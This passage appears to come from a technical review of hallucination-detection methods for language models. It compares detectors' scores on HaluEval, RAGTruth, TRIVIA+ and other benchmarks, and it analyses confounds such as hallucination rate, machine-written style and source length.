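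Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested several detectors on HaluEval's question-answering data, where ChatGPT was asked to write false answers, and on the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned separately on each dataset, had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but 0.671 on RAGTruth's answers and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. The researchers conclude that deliberately generated errors are easier to detect than natural ones and make benchmarks misleading.

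Part of the gap comes from the hallucination rate, so the table also includes balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on that rate. The fine-tuned model's balanced accuracy is calculated from its published precision, recall and accuracy. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no training on these datasets.

| Dataset | Hallucinated answers | Fine-tuned, F1 | Judge, F1 | Fine-tuned, balanced accuracy | Judge, balanced accuracy |
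|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.996 | 0.825 | 99.6% | 81.5% |
| RAGTruth, answers | 18% | 0.671 | 0.617 | 80.7% | 82.5% |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.663 | 0.694 | 73.8% | 76.6% |

The judge's F1 is much lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but its balanced accuracy is slightly higher. If it had the same error rates on a balanced version of RAGTruth, its F1 would be 0.83, about the same as on HaluEval. HaluEval's inserted errors were no easier for this judge to detect than RAGTruth's natural ones.

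The fine-tuned model's F1 on a balanced version of RAGTruth would be about 0.78, so the hallucination rate accounts for roughly a third of its drop from 0.996. Most of the rest must come from something in HaluEval that a model can learn from examples but doesn't help an untrained judge. This is most likely ChatGPT's style, which only the false answers have.

The score of 0.996 is suspicious. Nobody checked these HaluEval labels one by one, and people who checked inserted errors in other datasets rejected between a fifth and a third of them. If even 2% of the answers HaluEval labels false are true, a detector could match those labels by recognising ChatGPT's writing, but not by judging only whether the answers are true.

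HaluEval has about 20,000 question-answering examples, while TRIVIA+ has 3,224 in total, so the model had far more to learn from. The length of the answers probably matters too. SelfCheckGPT, which had no training on either dataset, had an AUC of about 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.58 on RAGTruth. It compares sampled answers with each other. Two short answers that name different highways clearly conflict, but two correct answers of 130 words can differ in many harmless ways.

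*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports a similar gap for a detector that uses the activations of a separate model. The detector's AUC was essentially 1.0 on HaluEval and 0.83 on RAGTruth. A difference in hallucination rate between the two benchmarks can't explain this gap.

### Testing for style directly

A more direct test is to change a text's style but keep its facts. *Lost in Speech* (2026) does this with Russian articles and two detectors trained on synthetic hallucinations. RemBERT flagged 35.2% of the truthful articles in their original form and all of them after a machine rewrote them without changing any facts. mDeBERTa flagged 58.6% of the rewritten truthful articles and 89.3% of the synthetic hallucinations. RemBERT was therefore reacting strongly to machine-written style, while mDeBERTa still partly distinguished true articles from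 false ones.

Even so, both detectors did at least as well on real articles as on the synthetic test data. RemBERT had an F1 of 0.819 on the real Russian articles and 0.786 on the synthetic ones. A detector can rely partly on style and still be useful, as long as it doesn't have to classify truthful machine-written text.

*HalluPeer* (2026) found that a detector trained on inserted errors can also catch natural ones. A Qwen model trained on scientific peer reviews with inserted errors caught all 20 hallucinations that annotators had found in 1,161 real reviews. But it wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250, so fewer than one in ten flagged reviews had a real error. Twenty cases are also too few to show that the model misses almost none, since a detector that catches 86% of such errors would catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

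Natural datasets can also contain clues. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 4.4% of GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth contain a hallucination, compared with 51.2% of those from Llama 2 7B. In a test set with equal numbers of answers from these two models, a detector that recognised which model wrote each answer and flagged everything by Llama 2 would catch 92% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 34% of the clean ones. It would reach a balanced accuracy of 79% without reading the source. To rule this out, researchers would have to report scores separately for each model that wrote the answers.

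### Long source texts

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that every detector had a lower F1 on TRIVIA+ when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
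| Judge with examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Judge, optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |

But hallucinations are also rarer in this group. The share of hallucinated answers is 40.0% for short sources and 27.8% for long ones. If a detector catches a share $r$ of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, and $\pi$ is the share that are hallucinated, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f + \pi}$$

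On TRIVIA+ as a whole, the judge has an $r$ of 0.82 and an $f$ of about 0.29. If both stayed constant, its F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.64 as the hallucination rate dropped from 40.0% to 27.8%. Its actual F1 fell by the same amount, from 0.71 to 0.62, so there is little evidence that long sources made the judge worse.

The same calculation predicts that the fine-tuned Mistral model's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.61. It actually fell from 0.725 to 0.504, more than twice as much. The researchers had left out the longest 16% of its training examples, so it was not trained on the longest sources. SelfCheckGPT's score also fell much more than the change in rate would explain.

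Some detectors can't process long sources. ReDeEP, which uses a model's attention patterns, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test responses on a 95 GB graphics card, depending on the model's size.

### The first hallucinated token

A model may be uncertain about the name of Afonso II's mother, but once it has written "Urraca", it is unlikely to be uncertain about the next words, "of Castile". Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested whether hallucinated spans generally follow this pattern.

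They used RAGTruth responses from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, because these models are open and their probabilities can be reproduced. For each token, they calculated several measures of uncertainty. The most useful was entropy, which is high when a model is undecided about the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $v$ at position $t$. Snel and Oh then grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the span and compared each group with the tokens outside any marked span.

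Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated span from correct tokens with an AUC close to 0.8 for all four models. For later tokens, the AUC was only slightly above 0.5 with every measure. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so these measures can barely distinguish most of a typical span from correct tokens.

Checks that run while a model is still writing work best if they pause to look something up just before the model chooses the first wrong token. If the detector misses that point, the later tokens give little further warning.

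An AUC of 0.8 is still too low for a practical alarm. If entropy follows a bell curve for both first hallucinated tokens and correct tokens, a detector with this AUC would catch a little under half of the former while wrongly flagging a tenth of the latter. RAGTruth answers average about 130 words and half a hallucinated span, so the detector would raise about 13 false alarms per answer. Snel and Oh also found that the result varied a lot between responses, and they present the study as an analysis, not as a finished detector.

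The pattern may also arise because the first word of any phrase tends to be harder to predict than the rest, whether the phrase is true or false. RAGTruth's spans often start with a word that isn't wrong, such as "between" in the ultrasound example. Snel and Oh compared the spans with tokens at the beginning of clean responses, but a closer comparison would use the first words of correct phrases in the middle of a response. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the signal comes from the error and how much from the start of a phrase.

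### Decision models as judges

In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five decision models on five types of hallucination. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, of gpt-6-sol and the three strongest decision models. The examples of contradicted and fabricated facts come from FAVABench and HADTest, and the examples of conflicts with a source come from RAGTruth.

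| Type of hallucination | pplx | jev | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 79 | 75 | 78 | 82 |
| Fabricates or overstates facts | 80 | 81 | 83 | 82 |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond the source | 83 | 83 | 64 | 83 |
| Contradicts itself | 73 | 69 | 67 | 77 |
| Fails to follow an instruction | 71 | 62 | 54 | 79 |

Running pplx on all 9,852 items cost about $0.21 and took about 0.3 seconds per verdict, compared with $30.80 and 2.1 seconds for gpt-6-sol. Where the two are equally accurate, pplx seems clearly preferable.

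pplx and gpt-6-sol tied on RAGTruth overall, but pplx did much worse on responses from stronger models. Its balanced accuracy was 85% on responses written by Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but only 54% on those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hardly better than guessing. gpt-6-sol scored about 80% on both groups. One reason may be that stronger models make fewer errors per response. pplx caught 96% of responses with at least three marked spans but only 57% of those with one, while gpt-6-sol caught 91% of those with one. Someone checking a strong model would probably be better off with gpt-6-sol.

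Natural errors in FAVABench can also be compared with inserted errors in HADTest, using judges that were not trained on either dataset. For contradicted facts, gpt-6-sol's balanced accuracy was 67.3% on FAVABench and 80.4% on HADTest. It missed fewer of the natural errors (17% compared with 28%), but it scored lower on FAVABench because it flagged 48% of the clean responses there, compared with 12% in HADTest. FAVABench's responses are long and contain many claims, which gave the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. It may also have found errors that the annotators missed. These results show only that the natural dataset is harder to score well on, not that its errors are harder to find.

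gpt-6-sol missed 41% of fabricated facts in FAVABench, compared with 8% in HADTest. FAVABench's category includes opinions and statements nobody could verify, whereas HADTest's contains invented people, things and attributions. The difference may therefore come as much from the definitions as from how the errors arose.

A user can also pass a decision model's least certain verdicts to another model. On RAGTruth, passing 20% of pplx's verdicts to jev raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, at just over 1% of gpt-6-sol's cost. Liu, Xue and colleagues chose that 20% on the test data. When they chose it on separate data, balanced accuracy was 84.2%, and the lead over gpt-6-sol was no longer statistically clear.

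A detector's confidence alone is a poor guide to which of its verdicts are wrong. gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

### How current the tested models are

Many of these results come from old models. The RAGTruth detector that leads SHAM-Bench is based on Llama 2, from 2023. The TRIVIA+ judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and Snel and Oh's four models are from 2023. GPT-5-mini is newer, but it was small even for a model released in 2025.

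gpt-6-sol is the newest general-purpose model with published scores on these datasets. There appear to be none for Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. Qiu and colleagues tested the slightly older Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on HaluCheck, which also includes records of AI agents planning and using tools. A detector has to judge whether the agent invented a premise, called a tool wrongly or misread a result. The best of the 14 models was right 72.4% of the time in English and 64.6% in Chinese, with half credit for answering "uncertain". On descriptions of things that don't exist, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often answered "uncertain", while some smaller models flagged more of them. Qiu and colleagues think the smaller models may simply have been overconfident.

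### One dataset or several

The best-supported finding is that detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. SHAM-Bench and the tests by Rykov and colleagues both show this loss, and Qiu and colleagues found that fine-tuned detectors did not reliably transfer to new data. These studies used different models and several kinds of text. A detector's good score on its own test set is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another company's documents.

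In several studies, finding the exact words that are wrong was also harder than detecting that something is wrong. GPT-4o's fact-by-fact check had an average precision of 62.4 on English PsiloQA answers, but its overlap with the labels was only 25.8%. The HaluCheck results fit the same pattern.

The evidence on inserted errors is more mixed. Trained detectors get nearly perfect scores on HaluEval in two separate studies, but the difference in style between its true and false answers is unusually obvious. Detectors do much worse on HADTest and HaluCheck, whose errors are also inserted. The near-perfect scores are therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in HaluEval than of a problem with inserted errors in general.

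Other findings each rest on one dataset. The first-token pattern and the tie between pplx and gpt-6-sol on conflicts with a source come from RAGTruth, and the figures on long sources come from TRIVIA+. It would be useful to repeat the first-token analysis on Mu-SHROOM, because its narrower spans are more likely to begin with the incorrect word.
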